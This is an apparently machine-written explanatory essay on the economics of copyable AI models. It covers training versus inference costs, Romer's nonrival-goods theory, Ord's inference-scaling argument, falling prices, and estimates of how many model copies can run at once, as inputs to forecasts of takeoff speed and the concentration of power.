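# Copyable AI models: what near-free copying means for the speed of takeoff and the concentration of power

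## What can be copied and what cannot

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer file that costs almost nothing to duplicate and can run on many computers at once. Skilled human labour is different, because training a second surgeon costs about as much as training the first. From this difference, people have predicted that economic growth or AI progress could become far faster than today's, since a firm could add workers about as fast as it could add computers. They have also predicted that power could concentrate in the few companies or states that own the best models and the machines to run them. Neither prediction follows from cheap copying alone, because a model does no work until somebody runs it, and running it takes things that nobody can duplicate for free.

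### From training to a running copy

Most current models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make them. In training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths, called weights, whenever the network makes a mistake. The heaviest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The computation used in training is called training compute, and the developer needs it only once per model.

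The finished model is small by comparison. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model with 2.8 trillion weights, according to the company's description, *Kimi K3*. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

Using the trained model is a separate step called inference, and it requires inference compute every time. A computer loads the weights, takes in a request and produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For forecasts, a copy means one running instance of the model with its own task and working memory. A thousand copies can run from one file, and duplicating the file doesn't add a copy unless a computer runs it.

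Copying a model's weights is nearly free, but running the copy requires chips with enough memory. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding Kimi K3's weights alone takes 20 of these chips. The model also needs working memory, because it stores intermediate results at each layer for every token of a conversation to avoid computing them again. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that a single conversation of 128,000 tokens takes about 42 gigabytes on Llama-3-70B, an older model with 70 billion weights. That is more than half of an H100's memory, not counting the weights.

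Copies running on one machine can share the weights, though. As *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains, the chip has to read the weights from memory at each step of output, and one reading can serve a whole batch of requests. Each request still needs its own arithmetic and working memory. Adding requests to the batch lowers the chip time per request until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Beyond that point, adding more only slows them all down.

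### Rival, nonrival and excludable goods

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it precludes another's, and nonrival if any number of people can use it at once. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) took these terms from public finance and built a theory of growth on them, for which Paul Romer later shared a Nobel prize. Model weights are nonrival, while chips, memory, electricity and human time are rival.

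Model weights can be treated as nonrival even though they are always stored on a physical disk, which is rival. Romer treated engineering designs the same way. He acknowledged that nonrivalry is an idealisation, but replicating a design costs a trivial amount compared with creating it, which is enough for his argument to hold.

A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, whether by law, secrecy or technical means. Romer's *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years* distinguishes rivalry, which concerns what production makes possible, from excludability, which depends on the rules a society chooses. No law can make weights rival, but a company can decide overnight to publish weights it used to keep secret, and once strangers have downloaded them, it has no practical way to recall them.

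| Good | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| A published theorem | No | No |
| Weights that a company keeps secret | No | Yes, through security and law |
| Weights that anyone may download | No | Hardly, apart from licence terms |
| A chip and its memory | Yes | Yes |
| A kilowatt-hour of electricity | Yes | Yes |
| An hour of a person's work | Yes | Yes |
| A space in a shopping-centre car park | Yes | Hardly, since guarding it costs more than it is worth |

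The most common mistake in this area is to assume that the "no" in the second and third rows also applies to the running copies. Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025), in *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, make this mistake when they call "digital labor" nonrival and write that an AI customer-service agent can handle 1,000 queries as easily as one. The weights are nonrival, but the work is not, because 1,000 queries take many times the arithmetic and working memory of one. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, are more careful, writing that knowledge is in principle nonrival but that applying it depends on rival resources such as time, effort or computing power. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) makes the same distinction in its model, with a fixed cost for training and a further cost for each use, and rejects the idea that AI's marginal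 cost (the cost of one more unit) is zero.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers on 19 July because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026). Making more copies of the model's weights would not have let Moonshot serve more customers. By 27 July it had put the weights online for anyone to download. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that a company in that position can benefit because other firms can then run the model on their own chips.

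### Romer's replication argument

Romer illustrates why nonrivalry matters for growth with a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, the firm makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (The paper has "trillion" here, but 100,000 times 20 is 2 million.) If the firm builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers, it can make 4 million megabytes a year without designing the drive again.

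Now suppose that 20,000 hours of engineering would have produced a 30-megabyte drive, which the same factory and workers could make. With that design, two factories and 200 workers, the firm makes 6 million megabytes, so doubling every input has tripled output.

In symbols, let *A* stand for the ideas, *X* for all the rival inputs and *F* for the output they yield together. Multiplying the rival inputs by some number λ greater than one multiplies output by the same number:

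*F*(*A*, λ*X*) = λ*F*(*A*, *X*)

If better ideas are of any use at all, multiplying both must then do more:

*F*(λ*A*, λ*X*) > λ*F*(*A*, *X*)

Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, explains what increasing returns to scale mean for living standards. One more computer makes one worker more productive, but the code for the first spreadsheet made any number of workers more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person.

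The argument is hard to fault as far as it goes, but it has two limits that matter a good deal for AI. First, *X* has to include every rival input, so a country that doubles its chips but not its power supply has not doubled *X*. Romer and Jones both stress that a scarce input does not refute the argument, but scarcity may well mean that nobody can carry out the doubling. Second, the argument shows that returns increase, but not by how much. The tripling in the disk-drive case comes entirely from assuming that the extra 10,000 hours yield a 30-megabyte design. If they yielded a 21-megabyte design instead, returns would still be increasing, but only slightly. The size of the returns for AI, where developers can to some extent trade training compute against inference compute, has to be measured.

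### Paying for the first copy

The same property that helps growth is a problem for the firm that has to pay for the idea. The first-copy cost is what a developer must spend before it can sell anything. In an invented but plausible example, a model costs $500 million to train and $1 in chips and electricity for each task. In a perfectly competitive market, rivals push the price down to the marginal cost, here $1. At a billion tasks a year, the developer takes in $1 billion, spends all of it on chips and electricity, and loses the $500 million it spent on training. At ten billion tasks, it takes in $10 billion and still loses $500 million. Selling more lowers the average cost per task, here from $1.50 to $1.05, but never all the way to the $1 price.

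Romer uses the replication argument to show that if output rises in proportion to the rival inputs, paying every unit of each input the value that its last unit adds uses up all the revenue and leaves nothing to pay for the idea.

Scarce chips could push the price of a task well above $1, but the margin would not compensate a developer for training a model. If users bid the price up to $3, the extra $2 is a return on the scarce chips and goes to whoever owns them. A developer with its own chips would collect that $2, but it could have earned the same amount by renting the chips out and never training a model. Romer used this reasoning against earlier theories in which such margins paid for research.

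Paying for training therefore requires some departure from perfect competition. A government can fund it, or the developer can keep enough market power to charge more than its running cost, as long as the weights remain at least partly excludable. A developer can have this power without taking the whole market, as a natural monopoly would. In Romer's model, many firms each sell a different good above its production cost, new firms enter freely, and over time the margins just cover the cost of the research.

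### Skill that needs no second schooling

Ordinary software and cookbooks are also nonrival. AI expands the kinds of things a file can contain.

Romer's example of a rival skill is the ability to add. A design can be used in any number of factories at once, but a person who can add is in one place and works on few problems at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. *Human Capital and Knowledge* gives the example of a carpenter who knows that a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 has a right angle. If the carpenter writes this down, the text is nonrival and can be copied without limit. But each apprentice still has to read it and turn it back into skill, which takes time, and that skill is lost when the apprentice dies. In Romer's account, writing a skill down also takes considerable work, as teaching it does. The builders of early "expert systems", programs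 meant to hold a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, found writing it down much harder than they had imagined.

Much of the most valuable skill is never written down because it is tacit, meaning that people acquire it from practice and cannot fully explain it. Ide and Talamàs argue that modern AI changes this. A model learns patterns from examples, without anyone having to state the rules, and stores them in weights that machines can use but people cannot read. Any computer with enough memory can then apply the skill, so the second half of Romer's round trip, the schooling of each new worker, is no longer needed.

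Epoch AI, a research group, calls this property "train once, deploy many". By its rough estimates, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while one running instance needs only a few dozen. A developer can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on educating one person, because every later copy benefits. In Epoch AI's comparison, AI gets increasing returns from both innovation and replication, while human economies get them only from innovation. Writers on copied minds had imagined something similar long before such models existed.

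The comparison is too favorable to AI in one respect, because copies of one model all start from identical weights. Among a thousand graduates of the same school, who differ from each other, some will spot what the rest have missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current abilities as "jagged", with excellent results on hard tests but failures at some basic tasks, and copying a model multiplies its failures along with its successes. Ide and Talamàs assume that copies are uniform, giving every AI agent in their model the same fixed level of knowledge.

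### Two meanings of takeoff

Writers on AI use "takeoff" to mean a lasting, AI-driven increase in one of two rates, and they do not always say which.

The first is the economy. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Growth of 30% a year is about ten times the rate typical of today's advanced economies. Measuring from the earlier peak excludes growth that only makes up for a crash.

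Takeoff can also mean that AI capability improves faster and faster. This meaning has no threshold as clear as 30%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four OECD scenarios for the years to 2030, ranging from stagnation to accelerating improvement.

A takeoff in economic output and a takeoff in AI capability could each happen without the other, at least for a time. If companies ran one fixed model on ever more chips, output might climb steeply while the model's capability stayed the same. A laboratory might also improve its models at a quickening pace for years while factories, power grids and regulators delayed the gains in national accounts. Copying contributes to both takeoffs, since copies can do ordinary work and AI research, but evidence for one takeoff is not evidence for the other.

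A forecast of takeoff speed or concentration of power has to start with the chips, memory and electricity needed to run one more copy. Comparing those needs with the world's stock of chips gives the number of copies that can run at once. How much that number affects output depends on how well the copies replace human workers and how large the increasing returns really are. Some of the copies will do AI research, and if they speed it up, both the resources needed per copy and the number of copies will change again. The forecast then has to consider who else can obtain the weights, or something nearly as good, and has the chips to run them. Whether the market has one supplier or several, and how long one country can stay ahead of the others, both depend on this access. Finally, the forecast has to consider who can give the copies orders and who can make them stop.

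## Working out what one more copy costs

A cost sheet for AI labour has to include the chips, memory and electricity that each running copy uses, the human time spent checking its work, and the development cost, because someone has to earn that back. It should also show which costs are fixed (the same however much work the model does) and which are recurring (growing with the work).

### The cost sheet

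| Cost | Fixed or recurring? | When somebody pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Research, experiments and failed runs | Fixed | Before the model exists |
| Final training run | Fixed | Once per model |
| Copying the file | Recurring, but close to zero | Each time the weights go onto a new machine |
| Chips and memory | Recurring | For every hour a copy occupies them |
| Electricity and cooling | Recurring | For every hour the chips run |
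| Integration into a workplace | Fixed for each workplace | When an employer connects the model to its files, software and procedures |
| Human supervision | Recurring | For every task or sample of tasks that a person checks |

The first two lines require a choice between counting only the final training run and counting all development, including failed experiments. The cost of the final run is roughly what a rival who already knew the recipe would pay to build the model. The full development cost is what the developer has to earn back. Both figures are useful, but forecasters often quote the cost of the final run as if it were the full cost.

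Copying hardly registers. The 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would cross a 10-gigabit connection in about 21 minutes.

Chips, however, cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A $40,000 chip that lasts four years works out to $1.14 an hour. If the chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds 12 cents, for a total of $1.26 an hour.

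The cost per copy depends on how many copies share a machine. Thirty chips with 80 gigabytes each hold 2,400 gigabytes, of which 840 are free after loading Kimi K3's weights. If each copy needs 40 gigabytes of working memory (an assumption for this example), 21 copies fit. The machine costs $37.80 an hour, which is $1.80 per copy when it is full and $37.80 when it runs only one. Adding a chip would make room for two more copies at 63 cents an hour each, provided the machine could run the extra computation fast enough. A forecast about millions of copies should use the full-machine average of $1.80, since a large operator has to keep adding whole machines.

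Working memory should be listed as a separate cost because agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, use so much of it. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on the service OpenRouter, against 1.4 trillion for people. Most of what agents process is text they have already seen, which the machine keeps in memory between steps. A cost estimate will therefore overstate the computation if it prices every token as newly written, and understate the memory if it leaves out the stored text.

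Whether chips count as a recurring cost also depends on the time horizon. Anthropic has agreed to pay $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon for cloud computing whether or not it uses the capacity, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书透露大量信息* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's draft share prospectus. During such a contract, an extra copy on an idle chip costs the company little beyond supervision. Over a decade, the company can choose how much capacity to contract for, so chips become a recurring cost again. The longer horizon is usually the right one for takeoff forecasts, because they cover growth in the number of copies well beyond what the capacity already under contract can run.

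### Supervision

People tend to leave out the cost of supervision, which can be the largest cost. Suppose a task uses $2 worth of tokens (a million of them), and a person paid $60 an hour spends six minutes checking the result. The check costs $6, bringing the total to $8. If the price of tokens then fell 13-fold, the task would still cost $6.15.

A better model might need less checking, but how much less has to be tested. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a test of six models on its own staff's work tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met its standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but they are closer to employment than an exam is.

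Cost also gives employers a reason to keep people involved. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) estimate how the cost of an AI system rises with the accuracy an employer wants. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but each further improvement costs more than the last. At some point, it is cheaper to pay a person to handle the remaining cases than to train the system to get them right. The researchers apply this to 420 tasks that involve computer vision and find that a firm acting alone would profit from automating work that accounts for only about 11% of the pay attached to those tasks, mostly by automating part of a task. The share rises sharply when one system serves the whole economy, because the fixed cost is spread over many users. The 11% figure is for vision systems that firms adapt for themselves, so it can't be assumed to apply to general-purpose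 language models, though the rising cost of accuracy probably does.

Uncaught mistakes also cost money. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* adds a cost for the risks of unreliability, legal problems and damage to reputation, so a copy that is cheaper to run than a person is to employ can still be more expensive overall.

### How one company's spending divides

Anthropic's filings show a leading developer's costs in unusual detail. The company spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025 and took in $4.6 billion, according to 凤凰网's account of the draft filing. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

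These totals include the cost of developing models as well as running them. Sacra, which researches private companies, warns that the expense covers more than serving customers. Dividing it by revenue therefore gives only an upper limit on the cost of a sale. Anthropic spent at most 55 cents per dollar of revenue on compute for customers in the first half of 2026, and probably much less.

There is little public evidence on how compute spending is split between training models and running them. *Private Company Research Note*, an unofficial and anonymous compilation, puts Anthropic's training spending in 2025 at $4.1 billion. That would be about 56% of the year's compute bill, which is plausible, but the source is too weak to base a forecast on. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) assume that 20% of all AI compute earns revenue by running models, and call the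 assumption conservative. It makes sense to run any forecast that depends on this share at both 20% and 50%.

Developers also have little time to recover the fixed cost. More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in charts* (Azhar, 2026). The fixed cost is therefore spread over what a model produces before its successor replaces it, which may be far less than it could produce over the life of the chips.

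### Average cost

Let *F* be the fixed cost, *c* the running cost per unit of output and *Q* the volume of output over the model's life. The average cost is

*AC* = *F*/*Q* + *c*

Suppose a hypothetical model costs $5 billion to develop and $2 per million tokens to run. If it processes 10<sup>15</sup> tokens, development adds $5 per million tokens, bringing the average cost to $7. At 10<sup>16</sup> tokens, development adds 50 cents and the average cost falls to $2.50.

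| Lifetime output (tokens) | Development per million | Running per million | Average per million | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | $5.00 | $2 | $7.00 | $7 billion |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | $0.50 | $2 | $2.50 | $25 billion |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | $0.05 | $2 | $2.05 | $205 billion |

The next million tokens cost $2 in every row. A developer deciding whether to accept one more customer should use that figure, while an investor deciding whether to fund the model's development needs the average cost.

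The formula leaves out the costs of integration and supervision. Integration costs belong in *F* for each workplace that adopts the model, and supervision costs belong in *c*. Dollars per finished task are a safer unit than tokens for comparing models, since one model may need ten times as many tokens as another for the same job.

### When longer training pays for itself

A developer can often reach the same quality by training either a large model for a normal length of time or a smaller one for longer. The smaller model costs more to train but less to run, because the arithmetic needed for each token is proportional to the number of weights in use. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give the example of the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 tokens per weight. A common rule of thumb for getting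 the most out of a fixed training budget is about 20 tokens per weight.

Write *F*<sub>S</sub> and *c*<sub>S</sub> for the small model's training and running costs, and *F*<sub>L</sub> and *c*<sub>L</sub> for the large one's. The small model is cheaper overall when

*F*<sub>S</sub> + *c*<sub>S</sub>*Q* < *F*<sub>L</sub> + *c*<sub>L</sub>*Q*

Rearranging gives the break-even volume, above which longer training pays:

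*Q*\* = (*F*<sub>S</sub> − *F*<sub>L</sub>) / (*c*<sub>L</sub> − *c*<sub>S</sub>)

The break-even volume is the extra training cost divided by the saving on each unit of output. Suppose the developer in the example could spend another $1 billion on training and cut the running cost from $2 to $1.50 per million tokens. The break-even volume would be $1 billion divided by 50 cents per million tokens, or 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens. At 10<sup>15</sup> tokens, the longer training would raise the average cost per million tokens from $7 to $7.50. At 10<sup>16</sup>, it would lower it from $2.50 to $2.10.

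Nobody knows the volume in advance, and Zhao and Ren point out that the average saving differs from the chance of saving anything. If the developer sees an 80% chance of selling 10<sup>15</sup> tokens and a 20% chance of selling 10<sup>16</sup>, the expected volume is 2.8 × 10<sup>15</sup>, above break-even. Longer training then saves $400 million on average but has an 80% chance of losing $500 million. The comparison also holds only if the two models are equally good, since a small model that is cheaper per token but fails more often may save nothing.

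### Ord's argument: thinking longer makes each copy dearer

Developers can also get a better answer from the same model by letting it compute for longer. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and pick the best. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, analyzed how this changes the economics of copies. He first published the argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and then, with somewhat softer conclusions, in a technical report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025).

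When training ends, the developer can use the training chips to run copies of the model. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, those chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks, whether they run a hundredth as many copies or the same number 100 times more slowly. The model therefore has a much smaller effect on the world in its first days.

The cost of a copy's work is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by the price per token. Suppose a copy uses a million tokens to do what a person does in an hour. At $2 per million tokens, the copy costs $2, far less than the person. If it needs 100 million tokens to do the work well, it costs $200, and most employers would keep the person. Ord concludes that the first human-level systems might cost more than human labour for a while. In that case, governments and safety researchers could study the systems before they changed the economy,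 and a developer could not immediately use profits from them to buy more chips and run more copies.

When a job takes more tokens, stolen or published weights also save the user a smaller share of the total cost. In the example, free weights save $5 billion of the $7 billion cost of a job of 10<sup>15</sup> tokens. If the same job takes 100 times as many tokens, running the model costs $200 billion, and free weights save $5 billion of $205 billion. In the later version, Ord writes that this "somewhat" reduces the value of securing the weights. The qualifier matters because a thief who wants only a few answers, such as help with a chemical or biological weapon, can afford to spend heavily on each one. Longer thinking makes the same weights more dangerous in that thief's hands.

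Ord's factor of 100 is too high in one respect. He compares the long-thinking model with an equally capable one that was trained more, but that second model would usually be larger and so cost more to run. By the rule of thumb that weights and training data should grow together, 100 times the training compute means about ten times the weights and ten times the arithmetic per token. The model that thinks 100 times longer therefore costs about ten times as much to run as the larger model. The full factor applies only if the developer limits the size of the second model, for instance by training a small one for longer.

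Few tasks need the full increase in computation either. A user can apply 1,000 times the usual computation to a hard mathematical problem and nothing extra to a simple letter. If one task in 100 gets 1,000 times the usual amount, average computation per task rises about 11-fold. Ord also notes that the gains often level off after computation has risen by a few factors of ten.

### The same computation, used in training

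A developer can run a model at length to produce training material for the next one. The cost of those runs is then fixed rather than recurring, so nobody has to pay it again for each answer.

Forethought's version describes how DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero did this. A network proposed moves and judged positions. A search procedure called the network thousands of times to look ahead, and the two together were stronger than the network alone but much slower. The program played 25,000 games against itself this way, and the developers then trained the network to predict the search's choices. The improved network played better without searching, and it also made the next round of search stronger. Training a model on the outputs of another model, or of a slower version of itself, is called distillation.

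Copies of a distilled model need not cost more or be fewer, and its weights are worth more because they now contain the results of all that computation. Ord's conclusions about copies and weights therefore hold for computation used at deployment but can reverse for computation used in training. He considers the effects of computation in training more ambiguous, and thinks repeated rounds of such training might speed up AI progress while outsiders see less of it. A game of Go has a clear winner, and a proof or a program often has a clear test, but in fields without such a check, a developer may end up training the next model on answers that are confident but wrong.

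The break-even formula also applies to this choice. If a developer spends $1 billion on training computation that halves the number of tokens per task, work that used to take a million tokens costs $1 instead of $2. The developer recovers the $1 billion once the model has done work that would previously have taken 10<sup>15</sup> tokens. A developer with many customers therefore has good reason to move computation into training wherever it can.

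### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Even where Ord's argument holds in full, the high price may not last long. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about $0.30 per question with an OpenAI model. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

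The rate at which prices fall varies with the task and over time. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. When models first reach a given level of performance, its price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold. Earlier work cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found a wide range, with the cost of a correct answer falling 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

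If costs fall 13-fold a year, a hundredfold increase is reversed in about 22 months. The cost of an hour of human-level work would fall from $200 to about $15 after one year and little more than $1 after two. Ord's argument is therefore about a delay, though a delay of a year or two could matter a great deal if other things are moving quickly.

The estimate measures prices, which include a profit margin as well as costs. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competition removes it. If so, part of the early fall in prices reflects shrinking margins and would not free any chips. Companies can also sell below cost while investors cover the losses. Benchmark scores also leave out the costs of integration and supervision, and there is no reason to expect those costs to fall at the same rate.

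The price of the best available performance need not fall nearly as fast, because the best keeps improving. According to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a given level of performance quickly gets cheaper, but models do better the more their users spend on running them. If the cost of this year's best work falls 13-fold and next year's best model uses 13 times as much computation per task, next year's best work will cost as much as this year's does now.

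Spending figures suggest that buyers use much of the gain to get more and better work. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Chip shortages can also raise costs. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In the third quarter of 2026, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its compute and infrastructure expense fell from 2.08 to 1.72, and Sacra reports that the company mainly blamed $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute.

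The right price to use depends on the job the copies will do. Current models are good enough to answer routine customer queries, so the falling price of fixed performance applies there. But a developer will probably want its best model for AI research, and a forecast that cuts the cost of those copies 13-fold every year will overstate how many it can afford.

### Reading "free to copy" as "free to employ"

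The main mistake in costing is also to confuse the weights with the running copies. Forecasters make it when they assume that, after the first human-level model, the supply of labour is unlimited or the price of every task falls to zero, and leave out the cost of chips. One way to check is to double the amount of AI work in the forecast and see whether any cost rises. In the invented case, going from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> tokens adds $18 billion to the running cost, not including the cost of checking the work.

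## Counting the copies that can run at once

The number of copies that can run at once is the available computing capacity divided by the capacity that one copy needs. Both figures are hard to estimate, and published counts range from about 100,000 to nearly 2 billion. Some forecasters start from the chips that trained one model, others from one company's chips or the whole world's. They then divide either by the needs of one running session, which gives a number of copies, or by the computation that matches one person's work, which gives a number of worker-equivalents. A worker-equivalent is enough running AI to do as much as one human worker on tasks the AI can perform.

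### Reusing the training chips

A forecaster who has guessed a future model's training compute can estimate how many copies the training chips could run, without knowing anything else about the company.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could run at once on the chips used to train it. He assumed that training took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations over 115 days, or about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> a second. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, so a model with 500 billion weights needs about 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token. The training chips could therefore produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each.

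Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training data. With *N* weights, *D* training tokens, *T* seconds of training and *r* tokens a second for each copy, the count is

copies = (6*ND*/*T*) / (2*Nr*) = 3*D*/(*Tr*)

The number of weights doesn't itself change how many copies the training chips can run, because a larger model needs proportionally more chips both to train and to run each copy. If a successor has ten times the weights and ten times the data, and trains for the same length of time, it needs 100 times the chips. Each copy takes ten times the compute to run, so those chips can run ten times as many copies.

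Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected better software to keep the cost of a token roughly flat as models improved. 100 times as many chips could then run 100 times as many copies, and he estimated perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. Much of the gap between his count and Davidson's comes from this assumption. Falling prices for a fixed level of performance aren't enough to tell whether it is right, because the first human-level model will be a frontier model.

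The formula also assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it, which they usually don't. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes that training uses 40% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for running models. With 40% for training and 10% for running, Davidson's 300,000 copies would shrink to 75,000. But a developer also has chips it didn't use for the training run and can rent more, so the method gives a better estimate for a model's first days than for its first year.

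### Dividing by the computation of a brain

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would be enough to match a human brain, given the right software. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could spend about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day on running models, or 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> a second. By Carlsmith's figure, that would match about 100,000 human brains. Running around the clock, they would provide as many working hours as about 350,000 people on eight-hour days.

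This method requires no knowledge of what a future model will look like, but nobody has measured its divisor on a working AI system. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At the speed of human thought, about eight tokens a second, it would need roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations a second. The brain figure is 200 to 1,200 times higher. Either current models do a person's thinking with far less computation than a brain, or they leave out a good deal of what brains do. The brain method probably gives too low a count for tasks that models already perform well. Nobody knows how much more computation models would need for the skills they still lack.

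### Tokens per working day

A third method is to count the tokens a company's models write in a day and divide by the number of tokens that corresponds to a person's working day. Epoch AI applied this method to OpenAI as follows.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for running models | 44% of 1.1 million H100-equivalents (units of capacity equal to one H100 chip) | About 480,000 |
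| Operations a day | 480,000 chips at 5% to 30% of their peak | About 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Tokens a day, from the chips | 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 100 to 600 billion | Roughly 10 to 100 trillion |
| Tokens a day, from usage | 4 billion messages × 4,000 tokens, plus a quarter for other software | 20 trillion |
| Tokens a day, combined | Mixture of the two estimates | 19 trillion (median) |
| A person's tokens a day | 380 words a minute for eight hours | About 240,000 |
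| Workers at human thinking speed | 19 trillion ÷ 240,000 | About 80 million |
| GPT-5's tokens for a person's day of software tasks | Eight hours × 100,000 to 1 million | 800,000 to 8 million |
| Workers on those tasks | 19 trillion ÷ 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

An H100 can do about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the low precision used for running models, so 480,000 of them could do 8.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a day. The 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the second row are about 12% of that peak.

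Dividing by thinking speed assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. The software tasks avoid that assumption. They come from METR, an organisation that compares AI systems with people on tasks of known length. If a person needs an hour to fix a program and GPT-5 needs 500,000 tokens, then 500,000 tokens replace an hour of that person's work. But the number of tokens that replace an hour of work varies by task. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would amount to.

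For this reason, Epoch AI combined the two divisors, which gave a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. The median is about 70 times the brain method's result of 100,000, although Epoch AI gives the ratio as 500. The METR tasks are the better guide for forecasts about software or AI research because they resemble that work.

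The two estimates of daily tokens measure different things, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The estimate based on chips measures how much text OpenAI could generate, and the one based on messages measures how much its customers requested. The two would differ if many chips stood idle. Epoch AI also compares its figure of 19 trillion with the roughly 35 trillion tokens a day that Google reported for its own models. Sevilla thinks Google's total very likely includes text its models read as well as text they wrote. In that case, at eight tokens read for each one written, Google's models would have written only about 4 trillion a day.

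The rereading that Downing describes inflates the totals for agents even more, because the same page counts as new work each time an agent rereads it.

The 7 million figure already reflects the fact that AI doesn't sleep, because the 19 trillion tokens cover 24 hours and the divisor covers an eight-hour day. Multiplying it by three would count the extra hours twice.

OpenAI's capacity has grown since that estimate. Its compute spending rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, and Epoch AI now puts the growth at threefold a year. Epoch AI used the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres to estimate that the company has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, up from 1.1 million. If the model and the share of chips running it stayed the same, the estimate of 7 million workers would rise to about 11 million.

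### What fits in memory

A machine with *M* gigabytes of memory can hold at most (*M* − *W*)/*K* copies, where *W* is the memory the weights take and *K* is the working memory each copy needs, both in gigabytes.

Dean calculates how many copies could run at once on a hypothetical specialised chip from 2027 with 17.8 terabytes of memory. The model's 10 trillion weights, stored at four bits each, take up 5 terabytes. He reserves 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, leaving 11 for working memory. If each copy holds 20,000 tokens of text, he finds that 440 copies fit on one chip, so 1,000 chips could run 440,000.

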